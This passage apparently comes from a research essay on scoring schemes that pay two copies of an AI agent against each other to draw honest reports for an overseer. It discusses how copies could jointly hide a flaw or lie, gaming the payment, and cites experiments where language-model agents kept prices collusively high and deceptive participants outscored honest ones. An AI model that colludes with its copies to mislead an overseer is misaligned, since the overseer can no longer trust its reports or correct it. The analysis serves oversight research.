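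Training helps the overseer somewhat, because outputs sampled from two copies usually differ. When one copy reports the flaw and the other hides it, the zero-sum score rewards the honest one, and repeated updates should make honesty more common. But if both copies always hide the flaw during training, the algorithm has no honest report to reinforce. Hudson's experiments showed that zero-sum training can remove a learned habit of manipulation, but that habit had developed to improve the score, not to serve an outside aim.

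The overseer could also add each agent's ordinary score back to the zero-sum payment. The agents would then lose 0.08s again by lying jointly, and an agent that abandoned the joint lie would earn more than before. Copies with the same beliefs would have no arbitrage to exploit. But if the predictions guide a decision, the ordinary score would restore the agents' incentive to steer the overseer towards predictable actions, which the zero-sum payment was meant to remove.

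In experiments, language models have reached collusive outcomes without being told to collude. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language-model agents set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The agents kept prices above the competitive level, and seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. Higher prices raise each agent's own profits, so this behavior is closer to arbitrage between experts than to the pursuit of a shared outside aim.

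Probability scores may also fail without explicit coordination. In the peer-prediction experiments by Qiu and colleagues, deceptive participants with similar instructions sometimes outscored honest ones without planning to cooperate. Models that share training data, instructions or parameters could therefore give the overseer much the same misleading reports as deliberate colluders, and the overseer would find no agreement in their messages.
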